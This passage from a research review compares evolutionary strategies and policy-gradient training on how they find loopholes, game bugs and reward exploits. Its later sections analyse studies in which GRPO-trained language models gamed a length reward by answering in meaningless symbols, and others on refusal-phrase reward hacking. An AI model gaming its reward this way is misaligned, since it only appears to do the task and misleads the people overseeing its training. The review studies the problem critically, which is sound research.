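The policy gradient did best on the historical rules, tied with EvoPrompt on the synthetic ones, and did clearly worse than both EvoPrompt and plain sampling on the fictional ones. The percentages for the historical rules are consistent with an answer key of ten amendments per system. If that is right, the policy gradient matched 196 of 320 amendments, plain sampling 172 and EvoPrompt 171, so its lead is less than one amendment per system.

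Is a gap of that size more than luck? Liu and colleagues retrained the model on three historical systems with five strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty had little consistent effect, so those runs give a rough idea of the noise. Recall on a single system varied between them with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If every method varies that much, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about

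$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{32}} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

over 32 systems, and 3.2 points over 20. By this estimate, neither the policy gradient's lead of 7.8 points over EvoPrompt on the historical rules nor its deficit of 7.4 points on the fictional rules is likely to be luck. The order of the methods really does seem to depend on the subset.

Liu and colleagues explain that each planted system concentrates its weakness in one loophole, so there is less to gain from continuing to search. That could explain why the policy gradient loses its lead, but not why it falls behind plain sampling by 8.5 points. Training may have narrowed the range of plans too early. In a separate test on three historical systems, making the model's word choices more random during training raised average recall from 0.70 to 0.80, and making them much less random lowered it to 0.57.

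The wording of the rules also had a surprisingly large effect. The synthetic and fictional systems share the same mechanics and loopholes, but recall for plain sampling was 16 points higher in the fictional version, while recall for the policy gradient hardly changed. The measured gap between the two methods therefore depends on which version is tested.

On the historical rules, the policy gradient's plans also had higher precision and feasibility than EvoPrompt's. Precision in this table is the share of a method's plans that match something in the answer key. Feasibility is Gemini-3-flash's rating, from 1 to 4, of whether a real person or organization could carry out the plan.

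| Method | Recall, first plan | Recall, first five plans | Recall, all plans | Precision | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 44.37% | 57.19% | 61.25% | 90.85% | 2.80 |
| EvoPrompt | 43.44% | 50.31% | 53.44% | 78.73% | 1.91 |
| Iterative prompting | 31.87% | 40.00% | 42.81% | 79.32% | 2.78 |
| Plain sampling | 33.75% | 45.62% | 53.75% | 84.34% | Not given |

One of the trained model's plans for buying airline tickets matched nine out of ten amendments, so high recall does not require many separate discoveries.

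In the first column, the policy gradient already led plain sampling by more than 10 points, which is odd because a method's first successful plan should usually come from a model that training has barely changed. This lead was largest at the start, which weight updates can't easily explain, and some of it may come from chance or from how the study ordered the plans. The policy gradient's lead over EvoPrompt is easier to attribute to learning, because it grew from 1 point to 8 during the search.

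EvoPrompt's low feasibility probably comes from repeatedly combining and altering plans rather than from leaving the model's weights unchanged, since iterative prompting also leaves them unchanged and its plans were about as feasible as the policy gradient's. EvoPrompt's plans got the highest ratings for potential harm, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented institutional details. The feasibility gap was much smaller on the other two subsets, at 2.22 against 2.13 on the synthetic rules and 1.86 against 1.62 on the fictional ones.

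### Updating weights and selecting texts

EvoPrompt evolves texts without changing the model that writes them, so SocioHack compares updating weights with selecting texts. That comparison provides little evidence about the evolution strategies and genetic algorithms that trained the Atari agents, because those methods also changed weights. A closer comparison would use an evolution strategy to update Qwen3-30B's weights, with the same 60 plans.

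EvoPrompt may also have been handicapped by outdated scores. The published outline of the algorithm scores each new plan against the current list of prohibitions but shows no step for rescoring older plans. If the program works that way, a plan that relies on a prohibited loophole keeps its high score and remains a likely parent for new plans. The policy gradient keeps no archive of older plans, and its next batch is scored against the current list.

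Much of the recall comes from the model's training before the search began. Plain sampling found over half of the historical loopholes without any feedback, and those loopholes are public and may have appeared in the training data. Liu and colleagues repeated the policy-gradient training with four other models, and recall on the historical rules ranged from 46 to 52 percent. All four scored below plain sampling from the original Qwen3-30B, so changing the model affected recall at least as much as changing the search method.

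Unlike EvoPrompt, weight updates can carry learning over to new problems. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the historical rules and tested it on the other two subsets. At its best point in training, it beat the models trained directly on those subsets by more than 15 points. The comparison wasn't made on an equal budget, though, because the model had already trained on other rule systems and the researchers picked its best checkpoint.

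The scores depend on Gemini-3-flash at every stage, since it simulates the rules, writes the prohibitions and judges the matches. It seems fairly reliable as a judge, since its labels agreed with the human labels on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments, while the first two human annotators agreed with each other on 83. All 100 pairs came from the historical subset.

A model could score well by exploiting a quirk in the simulator, which would be an environment bug, instead of exploiting the rules. To check for this, the researchers asked the model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and its answers were unreliable. This is only partly reassuring, because policy-gradient training reinforces whatever behavior earned reward, whether or not the model could have predicted the reward.

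Counting loopholes gets harder in longer runs. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five historical systems and recorded between 12 and 65 supposedly different loopholes in each. But many of the later plans used the same basic trick, reworded to comply with the latest prohibition. The airline-ticket run produced 65 loopholes and still missed three of the ten real amendments, so a longer list does not necessarily mean a method has found more flaws.

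### Wuji and bugs that earn no reward

A game tester looks for bugs whether or not they raise the score. A crash usually adds nothing to an agent's score, but a tester still wants to find it. Game testing therefore measures how well a method reaches bugs, separately from whether training would teach an agent to exploit them.

A testing agent also needs an oracle, an automatic check that recognizes bugs. Crashes are easy to detect, but noticing that a skill does slightly too much damage requires a rule about how much it should do. In *Wuji*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design four kinds of oracle.

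The game tester Wuji combines evolutionary search with deep reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helps the agents play well enough to reach later parts of the game, and evolution keeps them from all settling on the same way of playing. It optimizes for both winning and visiting as much of the game as possible.

Searches with two goals commonly keep any candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose one agent wins 90 percent of its games and visits 100 different states, and another wins 40 percent and visits 500. The search keeps both, because each beats the other on one goal. It discards a third agent that wins 30 percent and visits 400 states, because the second agent beats it on both. Selecting on wins alone would keep only the first agent, which visits the fewest states.

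Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on a simple game and two commercial ones. It found three previously unknown bugs in the commercial games, and the developers confirmed them. Wuji's full combination of methods found these bugs, so we can't tell from them how much evolution contributed.

*A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) reports that its researchers contacted Wuji's creators but could not obtain the program for a comparison. Later studies have had to work from the published description.

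### 76 bugs in five commercial games

Researchers working with NetEase, a Chinese games company, compared five testing methods. They collected 76 bugs from the company's records and put them back into five of its games: a basketball game, a tank battle, a tower-defence game and parts of two role-playing games. They then ran each method five times on each game, for 12 hours per run.

Two of the methods, plain A2C and A2C with a curiosity bonus, are policy gradients. For the bonus, one network learns to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The first network predicts well in familiar states and poorly in new ones, so its prediction error can serve as an extra reward for reaching new states.

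The researchers reported the percentage of bugs each method found. The last column below shows this as an average number of bugs per run across all five games.

| Method | Type | Game states visited | Bugs found, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | No learning | 42.9% | 11.4 |
| A2C | Policy gradient | 41.7% | 12.6 |
| DQN | Value-based | 44.6% | 14.2 |
| A2C with curiosity | Policy gradient with a reward for new states | 51.6% | 17.2 |
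| Wuji | Evolution and reinforcement learning, with a goal of exploring | 49.6% | 17.6 |

A2C, the policy gradient method, barely beat random play on its own. Wuji found five more bugs per run than A2C alone, but A2C with curiosity found 4.6 more without evolution. Wuji's advantage of 0.4 bugs per run over A2C with curiosity was not consistent across games. It did better on three and worse on two. A2C with curiosity found 36 percent of the crash bugs, compared with 22 percent for Wuji, but Wuji found more of the errors in game logic and display.

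Wuji differs from A2C in several ways, including its use of a population and its goal of exploring. The experiment included no version of Wuji without that goal and no purely evolutionary tester. The results suggest that most of Wuji's advantage could come from rewarding exploration, but they don't rule out that evolution helps.

Agents that played well missed some bugs. In the tower-defence game, the screen showed an attack value of 10 instead of zero after a player destroyed all of their own towers. Only random play found this bug, because the learning agents earned reward for adding towers and lost it for destroying them. In one of the role-playing games, random play found four bugs that the other methods missed. These bugs appeared only if an agent kept playing when it could have completed the task, and the learning agents completed it to get the reward.

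Other bugs needed skilful play. Random play never found the bugs in certain tower-defence skills, which become available only in the last 45 seconds of a match. However, an agent that only tries to win will miss the first sort of bug.

Across all their runs, the five methods together found 40 of the 76 bugs, more than twice as many as the best method found in an average run. Running several methods may therefore help more than choosing the best one.

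The researchers also checked whether methods that covered more of a game found more of its bugs. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For game states visited, τ was between 0.65 and 0.83 in four games but only 0.20 in tower defence, where Wuji visited the fewest states and still found the second-most bugs. For lines of code executed, τ was between 0.21 and 0.45 across the five games, lower than for states in every game except tower defence. Much of a game's code runs within minutes of ordinary play, so an agent can easily execute a line without reaching the unusual situation in which that line goes wrong.

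### Language-model testers

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, compared their own version of Wuji with ReAct and Titan, two testers based on the language model GPT-4o. ReAct is a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. Titan, which the researchers built, adds advice from expert testers, a record of the actions it has tried in each state, and a prompt to reconsider its approach when it stops making progress. The comparison used 20 tasks from two large online role-playing games, with bugs taken from the developers' reports.

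| Tester | Tasks completed | States visited | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 95% | 73% | 82% |
| ReAct | 83% | 60% | 45.5% |
| Wuji | 82% | 55% | 45.5% |
| Professional human testers | 100% | 34% | 18% |

The human testers completed every task but visited the fewest states and detected the fewest bugs. A tester who finishes a task efficiently has little reason to stray from the usual route, and many bugs are located away from it.

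The bug percentages are based on very few bugs. They match 9, 5, 5 and 2 out of 11, although the paper's text refers to nine bugs. The test also put Wuji at a disadvantage. Wuji had to learn each task from scratch within an hour, while the language model began with a great deal of general knowledge about games. Wuji's run also ended as soon as it completed the task, so an agent that learned quickly lost its chance to explore.

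Titan and ReAct used the same language model, so the difference between them must come from Titan's additions. Wang and colleagues found that the most valuable addition was the one that tracks earlier attempts and has the agent reconsider when it is stuck. It steers the agent away from actions that have repeatedly made no progress and toward ones it hasn't tried. This also favours new behaviour, but without evolution or policy gradients.

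### Testers that aim for unvisited places

Evolutionary testers can also explicitly aim for coverage. *Scenario-Driven Neuroevolution* (2026) describes Neatest, which tests games written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. Neatest picks a line or branch of the program that no test has reached and evolves neural networks to play the game until one reaches it. It then replays that network with different random seeds, stores it if it reaches the target reliably, and moves on to the next.

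The replay step would help developers who need a repeatable test, but it could discard a discovery that doesn't repeat reliably, such as the network that exploited the Q\*bert bug in only some of its games.

Working on one target at a time can also discard networks that miss their own target but come close to another. *Many-Objective Neuroevolution for Testing Games* (2025) extends Neatest to pursue all the targets at once, so the search can keep such networks. On 20 Scratch games, this improved overall coverage and considerably shortened the search. The idea is similar to MAP-Elites, with parts of the program in place of kinds of behaviour. But these results are for code coverage, which the NetEase comparison suggests is a weak guide to the number of bugs.

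*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learn to test games. Developers choose a reward that encourages the agents to explore a game or exploit its mechanics. The study reports that the agents increased test coverage and found unintended mechanics, exploits and bugs in several types of game.

Go-Explore, the exploration method that ran into a bug in Montezuma's Revenge, can also test large 3D games. Lu, Stevenson and Verwey use it in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* to look for places where a player can fall through the floor or get stuck in a wall. Their tester saves checkpoints across the map and chooses promising ones to explore from. It also uses the game's navigation mesh, a map of where characters should be able to walk. Starting partway through a game, as Salimans and Chen did with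 a human recording of Montezuma's Revenge, makes bugs deep in the game easier to reach. Both evolutionary search and policy-gradient training could use this technique.

### Rewarding new behaviour

In game testing, the clearest evidence for rewarding new behaviour comes from the two versions of A2C, which differ only in the curiosity bonus. With the bonus, the agent found over a third more bugs. The bonus made this policy-gradient method nearly as good at finding bugs as a method that included evolution.

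SocioHack rewards new behaviour less directly. Once the program has prohibited an exploit, repeating it earns nothing, so the model must find a different one to earn reward. The prohibitions are not enough by themselves. Iterative prompting supplied the same kind of growing list without updating the model, and on the historical rules it found fewer loopholes than plain sampling with no list. Policy-gradient training, which could change what the model proposed in response to the prohibitions, found the most loopholes on those rules. Liu and colleagues did not run the policy gradient without the prohibitions, so it is unknown how much the prohibitions contributed.

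Rewarding novelty affects whether an agent finds a bug more than whether it keeps using it. A curiosity bonus shrinks as a state becomes familiar, so an agent that reaches a bug this way has a lasting incentive to return only if the bug also yields ordinary reward. Researchers who inspect only the final policy could miss most of the bugs the agent triggered during training. To count fairly what each method finds, they would need to record bugs throughout training, as the game testers do.

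## Fine-tuning language models: evolution strategies against GRPO

Evolution's reputation for exploiting flaws comes mostly from games and simulators, but in one direct comparison on language models, only the policy-gradient method did so. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model with an evolution strategy (ES) and with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, on a reward that was easy to cheat. Only GRPO produced models that cheated. The scoring worked exactly as written, so the flaw was a reward loophole.

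The study, which first appeared in September 2025, was also the first to successfully use ES to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters. It tested only 30 noisy copies per update, whereas several earlier projects used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. The comparisons with reinforcement learning covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a separate puzzle experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that equals a target, ES beat every version of PPO and GRPO that the team tried. With Qwen2.5-7B, ES solved 66.8 percent of the test problems, compared with 57.5 percent for the best policy-gradient version.

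### A reward for short answers

The cheating appeared in a different test, which rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for concise answers. The reward was

$$R = -\,\bigl|\,\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)\,\bigr|$$

where y is the model's answer, s is the shortest correct answer and len counts characters. The best possible reward is zero. For the prompt "Name one primary color", s is "Red", so three random symbols score as well as the right word.

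Training used only two questions, with the reference answers "8" and "No". The test used eight others, including the one about colours. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the results so that 1 means the answer is exactly as long as the reference and 0 means its length is off by 2,000 characters. On that scale, a model that answered every test question with a single character would score 0.999. "The capital of France is Paris." would score 0.987, because the reference answer is just "Paris".

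Both methods trained for 1,000 rounds. For each question in a round, GRPO sampled 30 answers from the model, while ES took one answer from each of 30 noisy copies of the model. GRPO, unlike ES, could include a penalty of strength β for KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how differently two models assign probabilities to the same text, and it is zero when they agree completely.

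With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced models that answered in short strings of meaningless symbols. Larger penalties prevented this, and ES never produced such models. The table gives means and standard deviations over four runs for each setting whose average reward was above 0.85.

| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Cheating seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
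| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

For the two settings where some GRPO models cheated, these averages include only the models that did not. Qiu and colleagues write that ES avoided cheating even though its reward was comparable to GRPO's at those settings, but the table shows comparable reward only for the GRPO models that did not cheat. A model that had fully learned the trick could have scored close to 0.999. The better ES setting averaged 0.919, or about 160 characters off, so ES may never have reached the scores that cheating makes possible.

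### Few runs, and different ways of answering

Qiu and colleagues don't report how many of the eight GRPO runs at the two lowest penalties cheated. None of the 12 ES runs cheated. They covered three noise settings, one of which is missing from the table. That is encouraging, but a method that cheats in 22 percent of its runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing 12 clean runs.

Cheating appeared in the GRPO runs at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.0167, which is only a slightly stronger penalty. Four runs are too few to tell whether the stronger penalty prevented it. If a quarter of runs cheated at both settings, there would still be a 32 percent chance of seeing no cheating in four runs. The difference in KL divergence is also uncertain. GRPO's average at β = 0.0167 is about twice that of the ES setting with a similar reward, but the gap is only about 1.9 standard errors.

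Another difference is that during training the noisy copies in ES used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, while GRPO sampled its answers. Suppose the original model answers with a stray symbol once in a thousand tries. With 60 answers per round, GRPO would produce one about every 17 rounds, and in a group of long answers it would receive a large advantage. Under greedy decoding, the symbol would appear only if a weight change made it the most likely token. The original model presumably gives "8" a higher probability than a stray symbol as the answer to 3 + 5, and since both get the same reward, the reward doesn't particularly push ES to reverse that order.

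Step size also complicates the comparison. In further runs with four learning rates, GRPO's reward exceeded 0.85 only at the highest rate, with β at 0 or 0.01. At the two lowest rates, its rewards stayed close to the original model's. GRPO may have cheated partly because it needed large steps to raise its reward much in 1,000 rounds. Longer training with smaller steps would be a fairer test, but Qiu and colleagues don't report one.

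No other group appears to have repeated the conciseness experiment. A poster by Qiu and colleagues presents the same results and lists "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) makes a similar claim, but most of Qiu's team works at that lab. The evidence that ES resists reward hacking in language models still comes from one experiment with one model and one very simple reward.

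### One stray symbol, or bad neighbours

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO adds randomness at every token, so it has many chances to sample one that cheats, whereas ES draws its noise once for the whole answer. Second, ES favours weights whose noisy copies also score well, and they argue that the noisy copies of a cheating solution usually don't. They also hypothesise more broadly that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward landscape, but acknowledge that direct evidence for this is still missing.

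The first explanation and the difference in decoding both fit the experiment well. A useful test would add greedy decoding to the version of GRPO with weight noise that Bai and colleagues have already built. If this removed the cheating, the cause would be the noise or the decoding, not anything specific to evolution.

The second explanation is harder to reconcile with this reward. If noise makes a cheating model print different symbols, the reward stays the same as long as the output length does. Cheating could therefore tolerate noise at least as well as honest short answers do. One could easily check this by adding ES-sized noise to the weights of a GRPO model that cheats and counting how many of the copies still cheat. Qiu and colleagues cite the humanoid robustness tests described earlier, but those tests did not cover exploits.

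Research on gradient-based training gives the second explanation some indirect support. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a link between how flat the reward is around a solution and how accurate a learned reward model is there. Pushing training toward flatter regions reduced several kinds of cheating, including answers that exploited a language-model judge through their format. If flatness protects a model, though, policy-gradient training can reach flat regions too. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the weight updates shifted much more in runs that cheated than in clean ones. Restricting the updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the cheating.

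### Better models from worse copies

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same lab, complicates the idea that ES needs nearby models that outperform the current one. It tracked how many of the 30 noisy copies beat the model they came from. A fair number did early in training, but the share fell to about zero partway through, and the central model still kept improving. This happened with two 7-billion-parameter language models, on Sudoku and Countdown, and with a small image classifier.

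The explanation depends on how random noise behaves when there are billions of weights. Near the current weights θ, a simple approximation of a copy's reward is

$$R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon) \approx R(\theta) + \sigma\, g\cdot\epsilon - \tfrac{c}{2}\,\sigma^2\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$$

where g is the gradient and c is how sharply the reward curves downward. The last term is the damage done by moving away from θ in any direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, the squared length of ε varies by only about 0.002 percent from copy to copy, so every copy suffers almost the same damage. ES then subtracts the average score, which removes the damage and leaves the middle term, the part that shows which directions are better.

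Dailey and colleagues checked this by measuring the same 300 random directions with different amounts of noise. Most directions that looked good with a little noise still looked good with a lot, even when every copy was worse than the original. Training with less noise produced more copies that beat the original, but progress was much slower. Following only the best of the 30 copies also worked, though not as well as averaging.

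These results are consistent with the second explanation because ES increases the average score of its copies, and the earlier averaging calculation showed that this average can rise even while every copy stays below the central model. But they rule out a simple version of the explanation, in which ES cannot settle on a solution whose neighbours are all worse. By the end of the Sudoku run, typical copies scored several standard deviations below the central model. Whether an exploit could survive in the same way depends on how much of its reward the noisy copies lose, and Dailey and colleagues did not study exploits.

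### How 30 copies can be enough

ES works with surprisingly few copies. Cognizant AI Lab points to a possible explanation in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning*, by Liang and colleagues, which proposes that only a small subset of directions in weight space drives performance on a task. If so, most random changes would include some movement along those directions, and 30 copies could be enough to find an improvement. They would almost never find one that lay in a single rare direction.

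That picture suggests that ES should reach an exploit along the important directions, such as giving shorter answers of any kind, as easily as it reaches a real improvement. An exploit that needs a single precise change would be very hard for ES to find. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

Other researchers are less convinced that tuning all the weights works well. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct ES is ineffective and unstable in large language models, because almost all of each update is sideways movement. Dailey and colleagues agree about the sideways movement. In their model, an update with step size α moves a distance α along the gradient, on average, and about

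$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

across it, where d is the number of weights and N the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as large. The two papers disagree about how much harm it does.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes failures with very small populations to z-scoring. With only two copies, the z-scores are always 1 and −1, so a tiny difference in reward counts as much as a huge one. This limits the influence of an exploit that earns a very high reward, but it also amplifies noise. GRPO normalizes its rewards in a similar way, so normalization alone is unlikely to explain why the two methods behaved differently in the conciseness test.

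### Drift and forgetting

Later studies found that ES moves much farther from the original model in weight space than GRPO does. Although the ES models have low KL divergence, it is therefore doubtful that ES resists cheating by staying close to the original model.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* explains the distance as a random walk. Most directions have little effect on the reward, so the sideways movement accumulates without anything to correct it. After T updates its length should be about

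$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

For a model with about 4 billion weights, a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies, this gives a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO moved the weights by 1.00 and 1.84 over the same tasks.

Three studies compared this movement with what the models forgot:

| Study | Distance moved by ES, relative to GRPO | Effect on other abilities |
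|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | About 1,000 times | ES lost about 10% on a commonsense test; GRPO stayed stable |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | 87 to 107 times | ES lost 3.7 points of general knowledge but gained 2.2 in following instructions; GRPO gained 0.8 and lost 1.3 |
| Ba and colleagues | 41 to 44 times | ES mostly preserved them |

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used ES to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown. The model had nearly finished learning the task after 200 updates, but it kept losing earlier abilities after that. They attribute this to the size of the weight changes and the fact that ES alters almost every weight. Their evidence comes from one model, one training task and one test of earlier abilities.

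In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation. They tested four models on more tasks and suggest that the forgetting came from overfitting to a small training set. Undoing most of the smallest weight changes barely affected performance on the trained task, so it seems that much of the distance the weights moved had no effect on behaviour.

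None of the three studies measured cheating, and a model can forget things without exploiting its reward. The studies do show that ES does not always produce the low KL divergence seen in the conciseness test. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ES drifted less than GRPO on Countdown (0.21 against 0.38), but training on maths then shifted the model's behaviour on chemistry questions by 0.62 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO.

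Abdi and colleagues also failed to reproduce ES's advantage on Countdown. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they got 53.0 percent with ES and 56.4 percent with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3 percent with ES and at best 31.0 percent with a version of GRPO. The gap between the two teams' GRPO scores is far larger than the gap between ES and GRPO in either team's results. If implementation details affect accuracy that much, they could easily affect cheating too.

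Ba and colleagues found that GRPO tends to concentrate on a narrower range of answers than ES, which could also affect exploits. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths with each method, then gave the original and both trained versions 32 tries at each question in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The original model got at least one try right on 90.4 percent of questions, the GRPO model on 88.4 percent and the ES model on 95.5 percent. GPQA has four options per question, so 32 random guesses would almost always include the right one, and the result reflects variety more than reasoning. On single tries GRPO did better, with 26.9 percent right against 25.1 percent for ES.

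If exploits behave like other answers, a model trained with GRPO would be more likely to end up using one nearly every time, while a model trained with ES would give it as one of several kinds of answer. ES models would then look safer on average, but they would still sometimes use the exploit, and someone who sampled many answers might find it.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO at three model sizes

Even among policy-gradient methods, which one leads to the least cheating can depend on the size of the model. In the refusal-phrase experiment described earlier, Yao and colleagues compared DAPO, RLOO and GRPO on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With the smallest model, DAPO led to about as much cheating as RLOO and clearly more than GRPO. DAPO's rate fell to 48.5 percent at 4 billion parameters and was the lowest of the three at 8 billion, while RLOO's barely changed.

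Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's clipping, which sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability. They suggest that larger models can use this to keep their answers varied, but they don't test the explanation by removing the clipping. GRPO was also the slowest of the three to gain reward with the smallest model, so part of its apparent resistance may have been slower learning. Comparing the methods at equal reward would help separate resistance from slower learning.

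The choice of reward mattered about as much as the choice of method. In other runs with the smallest model, Yao and colleagues replaced a reward based only on the form of the answer with one that also checked for keywords from the correct answer, and the cheating rate fell from 42.6 to 25.5 percent. A similar check in the conciseness test, requiring the answer to contain "Red", would have stopped the symbols from earning a reward under either ES or GRPO.
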